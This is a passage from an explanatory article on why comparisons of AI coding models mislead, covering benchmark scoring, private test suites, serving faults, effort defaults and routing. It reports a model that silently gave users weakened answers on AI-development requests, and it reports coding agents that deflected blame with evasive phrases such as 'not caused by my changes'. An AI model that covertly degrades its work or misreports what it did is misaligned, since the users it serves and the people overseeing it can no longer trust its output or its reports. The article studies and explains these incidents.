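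The gap between two models' scores also depends on the scoring rule. FrontierCode gives zero to any solution that fails a blocker. Suppose model A meets any given blocker 95% of the time and model B 90%, and the blockers are independent. On tasks with one blocker, A leads by 5 points. With seven blockers, A meets them all 70% of the time and B 48%, a lead of 22 points. With ten, the figures are 60% and 35%, a lead of 25 points. The larger gap may accurately reflect how much more often a maintainer would accept A's code, but it comes from the same difference between the models as the 5-point gap.

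Outsiders can check private suites by seeing whether two of them agree. Five models appear both in Cognition's published results for FrontierCode 2.0 and on the CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard. The table gives each model's highest published score on each suite.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | CursorBench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 52.9% |
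| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 47.7% |

Four of the models rank in the same order on FrontierCode and Cursor's suite, but Grok 4.7 is second on FrontierCode and last on Cursor's. The DeepSeek entries may be different releases, and several of the gaps between scores are small. Even so, a buyer considering Grok would draw opposite conclusions from the two suites, although both separate models well. Grok may write code that maintainers like but handle vague requests poorly, or it may work better in one harness than the other.

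### Cursor's evidence from its users

The most direct way to validate a suite is to compare its scores with users' outcomes. Jain says, citing a chart, that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience of model quality more closely than public benchmarks do. This comparison is the right kind of evidence, and few other testers could collect it.

The post gives too little detail to judge the claim. It describes the online results as a combination of signals about interaction and output quality, but doesn't name the signals in the chart or say how Cursor weighted them. They may include edits that stay in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-ups, which Cursor reports on elsewhere. The post gives no correlation figure, margin of error or user count. Jain also doesn't say whether Cursor assigned the models at random. If it didn't, some models may have received harder requests than others.

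Cursor adjusts its suite partly to keep it in line with online results. If Cursor changes the tasks or graders until the rankings match, the match is partly a result of those changes and may not hold for the next model. A fairer test would be to leave the suite unchanged, score several new models before release, and then publish how well those scores predicted the users' results. Even a good prediction would apply only to people who use these models in Cursor.

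### FrontierCode changes its tasks

Developers can also check a suite's rankings when a new version comes out. When Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, it published eight models' scores on both 2.0 and 1.1. The new tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security repairs and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and there are 43% more blockers. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code that the prompt doesn't mention.

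| Model | Version 1.1 | Rank | Version 2.0 | Rank | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 | 26.5 |
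| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 | 24.6 |

The spread from first to last grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, and Cognition presents the clearer separation as an improvement. To see how far the order changed, we can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models:

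**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

SWE-2 moved three places, which adds 9 to the sum of squared rank differences. Five other models moved one place each, bringing the sum to 14. With eight models, the rank correlation is 1 − 84 ÷ 504, or about 0.83. Without SWE-2, it rises to 0.96, since only the last two models then swap places.

LLMReference's *SWE-2* records that Cognition released its own model, SWE-2, in September 2026 and built it by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both models scored much lower on version 2.0 of Cognition's test than on version 1.1, and the models ranked near SWE-2 fell less. But SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version, deliberately or by choosing whichever training methods raised the score, the extra training should have helped less on the new tasks.

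This comparison is evidence against tuning to particular tasks, but it doesn't rule out a broader advantage. Both versions reflect Cognition's idea of good code, so training a model to meet those standards would help on either. Epoch AI also notes that Cognition runs models in different harnesses, including Devin, so some of SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 could come from the harness.

Chance may explain much of the change in rank. The version 1.1 figures probably cover the 100 hardest tasks, because Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* gives that model 58.2% on all 150. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, a score near 50% could easily have a standard error of about 4 points. SWE-2 led the next three models by at most 3 points, so its third place was uncertain. Most likely, SWE-2 was roughly level with those three on the old tasks and, like Kimi K3, is weak on the harder ones.

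### Composer 2.5 on CursorBench

Cursor's Composer 2.5 also did worse as CursorBench changed. The drop in its score is weak evidence by itself, because version 4.0 is harder for all models. Comparing it with the results of another model that Cursor tested on the same three versions is more informative.

| CursorBench version | Composer 2.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 (Max) | Composer's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
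| 3.1 | 63.2% | 61.2% | 2.0 |
| 3.2 | 56.1% | 61.5% | −5.4 |
| 4.0 | 27.7% | 34.1% | −6.4 |

Most of the relative decline came with version 3.2, when Cursor added problems on following instructions and using advanced tools. Composer lost 7.1 points, while Sonnet's score hardly changed. Claude Fable 5 lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points, depending on the effort level, and GPT-5.5 at Extra High lost 5.9. The change to version 4.0 was much larger but affected Composer's position less. Composer's score fell by 28.4 points, compared with an average of 24.7 for the other 25 combinations of model and effort level that appear in both tables. Among all 26, it fell from 18th place to 20th.

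Harder tasks alone can't explain why Composer fell behind Sonnet. Composer may be worse at the kinds of work that CursorBench 3.2 added, or its earlier score may have been too high because it suited the older tasks unusually well. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor trained Composer 2 in realistic Cursor sessions with the same tools and harness that customers use. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way and used CursorBench to choose between training methods, the model could have become a little too well suited to the benchmark without seeing any of its tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Training for Cursor's harness would also produce that pattern, and it would make the model more useful to Cursor's customers.

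Cursor could settle much of this by publishing scores for each type of task. If Composer did as well as before on new bug fixes and poorly only on the added categories, it has specific weaknesses. If it also did worse on new bug fixes of similar difficulty, tuning would be a more likely explanation. The result could also be due to chance, since Cursor doesn't publish the number of tasks or margins of error. By December 2026, Cursor no longer listed Composer 2.5 in its table for version 4.1.

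### Private and developer-made tests wear out too

Developers complain that public benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Developers' own tests have the same problem. On SvelteBench, which checks whether models can write working components for the web framework Svelte, 39 models tie at 100%. A Svelte programmer can still use the test to rule out models that fail it, but not to choose among those 39, which may differ a great deal on larger Svelte projects.

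CursorBench and FrontierCode have avoided this so far because their makers keep replacing the tasks with harder ones. Scores climb quickly between updates. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) shows the best result on version 4.0 rising from 51.8% on September 10, 2026 to 60.4% on November 11. Part of such a rise can come from the harness. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.2, cited in the same records, Cursor attributes some of that model's score to better prompts and other harness improvements. A small revision to the benchmark can also change how models rank. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at Max beat Gemini 4 Argon at High by 2.6 points on version 4.0 but trailed it by 2.1 on version 4.1, which has a longer time limit and altered instruction-following problems.

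### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's audits badly damaged SWE-bench's credibility, but they were possible only because anyone can read its prompts, tests and reference solutions. Anyone can look up the test that requires `get_annotation` and decide whether it is fair. Outsiders can't do this for most tasks in CursorBench or FrontierCode. Cognition does audit FrontierCode itself. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, its reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in the originals. This suggests that Cognition checks its tasks carefully, but also that a private suite starts out with many of the same faults as a public one. Readers have to trust that the company has found them.

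Outsiders can also run a public benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs SWE-bench Pro with the same setup for every model, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own machines, and now labels the benchmark as flawed. Replication can catch an unusual setup or a mistaken figure, but it can miss broken tests, because two groups can get the same score from them. Nobody outside Cursor can check CursorBench this way, so Epoch AI can only copy the scores from Cursor's leaderboard.

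Public benchmarks also get corrections from people with no stake in the maintainers' reputation. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, two because solutions had become public and two because every current model always solved them. It fixed another 19 after users reported faults or the maintainers found them in their own runs. A private suite could get some of the same help if its owner published old tasks after replacing them. Cognition could do this fairly easily because its tasks come from open-source projects, but Cursor would have to publish parts of its own product.

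## What providers change around a launch, and how it distorts comparisons

All the comparisons so far depend on a model's name referring to the same thing in every test, but a provider can move a model to different machines, change how much it reasons by default, or pass some requests to another model without changing the name. A launch gives the provider reasons to make these changes, because it has to find computing capacity for the new model, adjust its own coding assistant and handle a rush of users.

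A serving change distorts a comparison only if it affects one model more than the other:

**measured gap = true gap + (serving effect on the new model − serving effect on the old model)**

Suppose the new model would beat the old one by 4 points under normal conditions, but launch-week problems lower its score by 3. A developer who compares that score with the old model's score from last month will see a lead of 1 point. If the problems lower both models' scores by 3 points, retesting the old model on the same day will show the full 4-point lead. But if the provider has given its best machines to the new model, so that only the old one loses 3 points, the same-day test will show a lead of 7.

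| Serving change | Usual effect on a comparison of new with old | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and delays that cause timeouts | Hurts the busier model, often the new one | Documented |
| Spreading requests across unlike hardware | Hurts whichever model gets the worse machines | Documented, as faults |
| Lower numerical precision | Hurts the old model, if the provider cuts precision after launch | Alleged as a way to save money, and denied; a related fault is documented |
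| A different default effort level | Favors the model with the higher default | Documented |
| A new system prompt | Can favor either model | Documented |
| Trimming long conversations | Hurts the model that people use in longer sessions, often the old one | Documented |
| Routing requests to another model | Hurts the new model, if the substitute is weaker | Documented |

### Slow servers and missed deadlines

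A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can send in a given time. When a tester exceeds it, the server returns an error, and the harness waits and tries again while the task's clock may keep running. Suppose a task takes 100 calls to the model and has a 30-minute limit. At 12 seconds per call, the model finishes in 20 minutes. At 20 seconds per call, it would need over 33 minutes, so the run fails even though the answers are just as good. Higher effort levels make each call longer, so a busy server can lower scores most at the setting that should score best.

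Customers can see these delays, so nobody disputes that they happen. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a series of outages in the spring of 2026 and tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Testers can also see server errors and repeat the runs that failed because of them. They need to apply the same rule to every model and repeat only those runs, since repeating ordinary failures would give one model extra chances.

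### Sonnet 4 on the wrong servers

Faults that change the answers themselves are harder to notice. In August 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse responses, and at first Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what its engineers eventually found. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

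The first fault began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window, and 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

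The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups would probably go there too. A coding task can take hundreds of calls. A model can often recover from one bad step, but in an affected run the answers might be worse throughout. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse they were. If misrouting affected 16% of runs and lowered their pass rate by 10 points, programmers in affected sessions would get the full effect, but a suite's average would fall by only 1.6 points, which few private suites could detect.

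Two other faults overlapped with this one, and both affected how the server picks tokens from the model's probabilities. On August 25, Anthropic introduced an error on its Google chips that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English occasionally got a Thai or Chinese word in the reply, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

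The remaining fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different chips could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a flaw in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

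Suppose a model gives a closing bracket a 90% chance, a comma 6%, and everything else combined 4%. If the server loses the bracket, the comma's chance rises to 60%, and the program probably won't run. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected that Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 were also affected, but could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4.

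This is the best-documented case of numerical precision affecting a model's answers. Anthropic's fault was an accident, and its repair made some of the calculations more precise and slightly less efficient. Users usually suspect a deliberate change to save money. After the reviews are in, a provider could store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they take up. A later comparison would then make the next model look better than it is.

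Anthropic's tests had missed all three problems. The company ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups of users first, but its benchmark scores were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Different faults affected different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a standard load-balancing change.

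The faults would have made a competitor's model look better by comparison. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, so a developer who compared it with Sonnet 4 at the end of the month might have tested it against a version of Sonnet 4 degraded by the faults. The result also depended on where the developer bought access. The two token-selection faults did not affect Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

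### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex around the launch of its model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. Neither its product statistics nor its employees' experience showed an obvious problem, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to look for one full-time. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) gives their findings.

The engineers first made sure OpenAI's employees were using the same setup as its customers. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for some users and off for others. Flags make a fault hard to find because even ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. A new feedback command let the engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had run the model, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

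To find out whether hardware mattered, OpenAI's engineers trained statistical models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on factors such as the time of day, the version of Codex and the type of machine. They also ran test tasks on each type of hardware and noticed slightly worse performance on some older machines. The test tasks matter because retention alone would be weak evidence, since different machines may serve different kinds of customer. OpenAI removed the older machines that performed worse, but it doesn't say how large the difference was or which models had run on them most, so it is unclear whether the hardware differences favored new models or old ones.

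Conversation length was another cause. A growing share of sessions ran so long that Codex replaced the conversation with a summary, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as summaries accumulated in a session. Some were summaries of earlier summaries. If each one has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, such as an instruction to leave a certain file alone, the detail has only a 59% chance of surviving five of them. This decline over long sessions can favor a new model in a hands-on trial, because the tester usually starts it in a fresh conversation but remembers the old model from long, cluttered ones.

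The engineers also found a fault in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model can choose so that its output has the required form. The fault made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In some reports, the model deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose the file if something interrupted the second step.

Many users said Codex had become slower, although OpenAI measured faster response times. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying commands and waiting longer each time, so a task could take longer even with faster servers. The engineers also found an unnecessary delay of up to 50 milliseconds per request, but that adds at most ten seconds to a task with 200 requests.

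Several suspected causes turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's servers had started adding two extra line breaks around the descriptions of the model's tools, but this didn't affect performance. Neither web search nor the changes to Codex's prompts over the previous two months had made the results worse.

OpenAI concluded that the complaints came from a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex, such as connecting more outside tools to it, rather than from a single large fault. Someone who had added several tools since the summer would have judged the new model in a more complicated setup than they had used with the old one, which would make the new model look worse.

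This conclusion is plausible, since the engineers could inspect live servers and individual sessions, which outsiders could not. But OpenAI chose what to test and published few figures, and small effects are easy to miss. The company also found real faults after its usual statistics had shown nothing wrong, so statistics that look normal are a poor reason to dismiss users' complaints.

### Three changes to Claude Code

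In early 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, and this time the causes were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted after an idle period | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
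| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a Claude Code dialog box and later added reminders that they could choose another level, but most stayed with medium. Anyone who compared a competitor's new model with Claude Code at its default setting in March was therefore comparing it with a weaker setup than February's.

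Anthropic then raised the defaults to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for its other models. This biased comparisons in the other direction, because a Claude Code user who switches from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without changing the settings gets a newer model and a higher effort level, and may credit the model with all of the improvement.

The default effort level can also depend on the product. Claude Code sends its own effort level with each request, but a request without one gets the model's default, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Two testers can therefore both report results for Opus "at default effort" and have used different effort levels.

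In August 2026, users also reported experiments with effort levels in Claude Code. Such an experiment would give some users a higher level than others, so two people could test the same model on the same day and reach different conclusions. User reports alone can't establish that this happened, because answers also vary by chance. But such experiments are normal in consumer software. An OpenAI employee has said publicly that Codex's default thinking time can change and that the company runs experiments comparing versions of its products.

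The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available. The new version was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose Claude had found the loop that drops the last invoice and decided to leave a similar loop alone because it was correct. If the user then took a lunch break of more than an hour, the conversation would still include the edit but not the reason for leaving the other loop alone, and Claude might wrongly change that one too.

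The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff, and the company took more than a week to find it. Two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce. Most private test suites would also have missed it, because automated tests would not normally leave a session idle for an hour. The bug therefore affected people's impressions of the old model but probably not its test scores. It may also have used up customers' allowances faster, because the server had to reprocess more of each conversation.

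The third change was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed it on April 20.

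The earlier tests unsurprisingly missed a drop of this size. With pass rates near 65%, detecting a three-point difference between two separate sets of runs takes about 4,000 tasks for each version of the prompt, by the formula used earlier for a five-point gap. Anyone who tested Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days tested it with the instruction in place. The drop was the same for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so testing them side by side that week would have been roughly fair. But comparing Opus 4.7 with an old score for Opus 4.6, or with a competitor's model in another assistant, would have understated how good Opus 4.7 was.

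None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, the service through which developers send requests directly to the model. Tests run there would have shown no decline even while Claude Code was performing worse. A developer choosing a model for its own harness would have been right to trust those tests, but Claude Code users could not have used them to check whether the product had got worse. Assistants built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit that lets other developers reuse parts of Claude Code, would have had the 2026 problems too. The September 2025 faults, by contrast, did affect the API.

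Anthropic's explanation covers many of the complaints, but perhaps not all. The most widely shared one was an analysis that Nolan attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files, and dated the shift from late February into early March, partly before the first of the three changes. In early February, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task, and this may have contributed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning, though the model was still doing it.

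Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also complained that Claude Code was sloppy, even though he had set effort to the maximum. The lower default effort can't have caused this, because he had overridden it, but the deleted reasoning might have if he often returned to idle sessions.

### When another model answers

Routing can distort a comparison more than any of these changes, because the tester may be scoring a different model from the one they meant to test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, an automatic switch was supposed to send simple requests to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the switch had not worked for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who compared it with an older reasoning model that day may have been testing the fast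 model on problems meant for the slower one. Developers using the API chose the model themselves, so the failure would not have affected their tests.

That was a fault, and OpenAI fixed it, but Anthropic rerouted requests on purpose with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that classifiers checked each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Claude Code recorded the switch in its logs, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had responded. The API refused flagged prompts unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

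A tester could therefore report either of two scores:

**score with fallback = share answered × new model's pass rate + share flagged × older model's pass rate**

**score with refusals as failures = share answered × new model's pass rate**

Suppose the classifiers flag 8% of the tasks in a coding suite and send them to an older model. If the new model passes 72% of the tasks it answers and the older one passes 62% of the flagged tasks, the combined score is 71.2%. Without the fallback, the flagged tasks count as failures and the score drops to 66.2%. A competitor that scores 68% would rank lower only if the fallback is used.

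Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores with and without the fallback to Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the older model supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's main index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

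Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would do on the flagged tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, avoided this problem by comparing models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. This is a fair way to compare the models' abilities, but it leaves out security work and other flagged topics that some buyers care about. On all tasks, including those that Opus 4.8 had finished, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

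These figures are hard to reconcile with the evaluators' report that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 17.6% of the tasks on which Opus 4.8 took over, so if such tasks made up 35% of the total, the overall score would have been 21.0%. A score of 22.0% implies a share closer to 15%. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a refusal.

The fallback rate varied widely by test. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index and included those answers in Fable 5's score, which ranked first. According to a chart in The Batch, the rate was 100% on ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 would therefore partly, or even wholly, reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

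Anthropic also required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to test the model on those terms. Keeping data doesn't mean training on it, but owners of private test suites can't get a result for the model unless they accept the terms.

### Hidden limits on AI development

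For a couple of days, Anthropic also limited some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the original description of these limits from *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company's safety report on the model. The limits applied to requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by rewriting the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it ran (a method called steering), or using a version with a small amount of extra training.

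Anthropic reasoned that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. Anthropic soon agreed to make the limits visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to WIRED, quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. WinBuzzer (2026) reproduces the company's announcement that flagged requests would instead go visibly to Opus 4.8. A June 11 changelog entry in the current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

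Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so they would hardly have changed the score of an ordinary coding suite. A suite of tasks about training language models could have triggered them much more often. If it did, its owner would have seen a poor score with no refusal or log entry to explain it, and might have concluded that the new model was bad at this kind of work.

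### Denials and scarce capacity

Users most often accuse providers of secretly weakening their models when computing capacity runs short. Anthropic and OpenAI both deny it. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026, it added that it never intentionally degrades its models. The OpenAI employee who acknowledged changes to Codex also said that the company does not alter a model's weights or behavior in its API by time of day or in the months after release. He allowed for bugs, slower responses under heavy load and small random differences between machines, and said his statement did not cover model names that are meant to point to the latest version.

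There is good evidence that capacity was tight at Anthropic. In addition to the outages and peak-hour limits, there was rapid growth. Nolan reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April 2026, while it had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data-center deals than some rivals. In an internal memo reported by CNBC, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing power a "strategic misstep". A competitor has a reason to say so, but the memo is consistent with what customers were experiencing.

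A shortage gives a company a motive to cut quality, but it doesn't show that the company did. Stronger evidence would be the same model version repeatedly giving worse answers at busy times, with the same settings and task, after allowing for timeouts. None of the three investigations found this, but the companies were investigating themselves, and neither published enough data for others to check the findings.

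The denials also cover less than they may seem to. Anthropic says it lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten delays and help customers stay within their usage limits, both of which matter more when capacity is scarce. Whatever the reason, the change also reduced the computing power that Claude Code needed. The company could truthfully say that it had not degraded the model, even though users who kept the default settings got worse code. Fable 5's hidden limits deliberately made the model less effective, but to prevent certain uses rather than to save computing power.

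Quality can also decline unintentionally. A mistake that raises a provider's costs soon shows up in its accounts, but one that saves a little money and makes answers slightly worse may go unnoticed until customers complain.

A three-point loss distorts a comparison equally whether it comes from a bug or a budget cut, but the cause affects how long the result will hold. A developer who had tested Sonnet 4 at the end of August 2025 had good reason to test it again in mid-September, after Anthropic had repaired its own servers. Fable 5's refusals resulted from a policy, so a tester who repeated the science questions a month later could expect the same low score unless Anthropic had adjusted the classifiers.

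## How to tell whether a served model has changed

A retest can show that a provider has changed a model only if the test itself has stayed the same. In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gamers' slang for weakened. The model's accuracy on BridgeBench's hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank from second to tenth. But the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the older score came from six tasks and the newer one from 30 (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*). On the six tasks in both tests, accuracy had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%.

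### Six tasks, then thirty

The test counts the false claims a model makes when answering questions about a piece of code. Evan-dong's *Opus 4.6 Hallucination Rate Hit 33%* reports that it has 175 questions across 30 tasks, or about six per task. If the six shared tasks are typical, they contain about 35 questions, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by almost 3 points. Calcraft attributed most of the 2.2-point drop to a single fabrication, and BridgeMind had not repeated the runs.

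If the newer score is a simple average over the tasks, Opus 4.6 must have averaged about 64% on the 24 added tasks, which were much harder for it than the original six.

Neither BridgeMind's post nor Calcraft's reply explains why the older run scored 83.3% in one comparison and 87.6% in the other. The two figures may be different kinds of average. If a model gets two out of two questions right in one task and five out of ten in another, its average over tasks is 75%, but it has answered 58% of the questions correctly.

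Many users who complained about Claude Code that spring were right, but BridgeMind's evidence didn't support its claim. The three changes that Anthropic later acknowledged don't explain the lower score either. Anthropic had reversed two of them by April 10 and didn't make the third until April 16, so a retest in Claude Code should, if anything, have scored higher. The changes didn't affect the API.

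### What session logs can establish

Some users had better evidence, because Claude Code saves a record of each session on their machines. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, 2026. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo's widely shared GitHub complaint used the same totals.

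| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to a file the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Chance does not explain a change this large over thousands of edits. The ratio was unusually high in the first few days, at 21.8 reads per edit, but even without those days it fell by about two-thirds from the following week to late March. The user's interruptions of the model also rose from 0.9 per thousand tool calls at the start to 5.9.

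The logs are much weaker evidence about the cause, because the user's work changed too. The first row of the table covers about 1,200 edits and the last about 15,000. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March they were running five to ten or more across ten projects. Some agents did research for others, so the agent that edited a file may not have been the one that read it. The baseline is also short, because Claude had deleted the user's January logs.

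The sessions may also have used more than one model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, within the "good" period, and the listed methods don't include sorting the sessions by model. Part of the drop could therefore be a difference between two separately named models.

Claude wrote the analysis, and some of its inferences are doubtful. Claude reported that a script for catching evasive phrases, such as "not caused by my changes", fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behavior, so it couldn't have fired earlier. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would be a fair comparison. Claude also looked for signs that the model reasoned less when servers were busy. After March 8, Claude's estimates of reasoning length were actually 18% lower outside working hours, but it then picked out individual bad hours and concluded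 that Anthropic was rationing reasoning. Some of the 24 hours will look bad by chance.

The main dispute was about how much the model was reasoning. Claude Code had stopped showing the full reasoning in March, so Claude estimated its length from a signature attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the two had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical length had fallen by 67% by late February. Boris Cherny objected that Anthropic had only hidden the reasoning, but that can't explain a fall that came before the text disappeared. Adaptive thinking, which became the default on February 9, might explain it, and Cherny agreed that it would have affected the length.

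Logs like these can show that a model behaved differently in one person's work and roughly when that began, but not that its code got worse, since a model may also read fewer files because it finds the right one sooner. To test whether the code got worse, the user could have reset the project to its state in early February and given the model some of the same requests again.

### Rerunning a fixed suite

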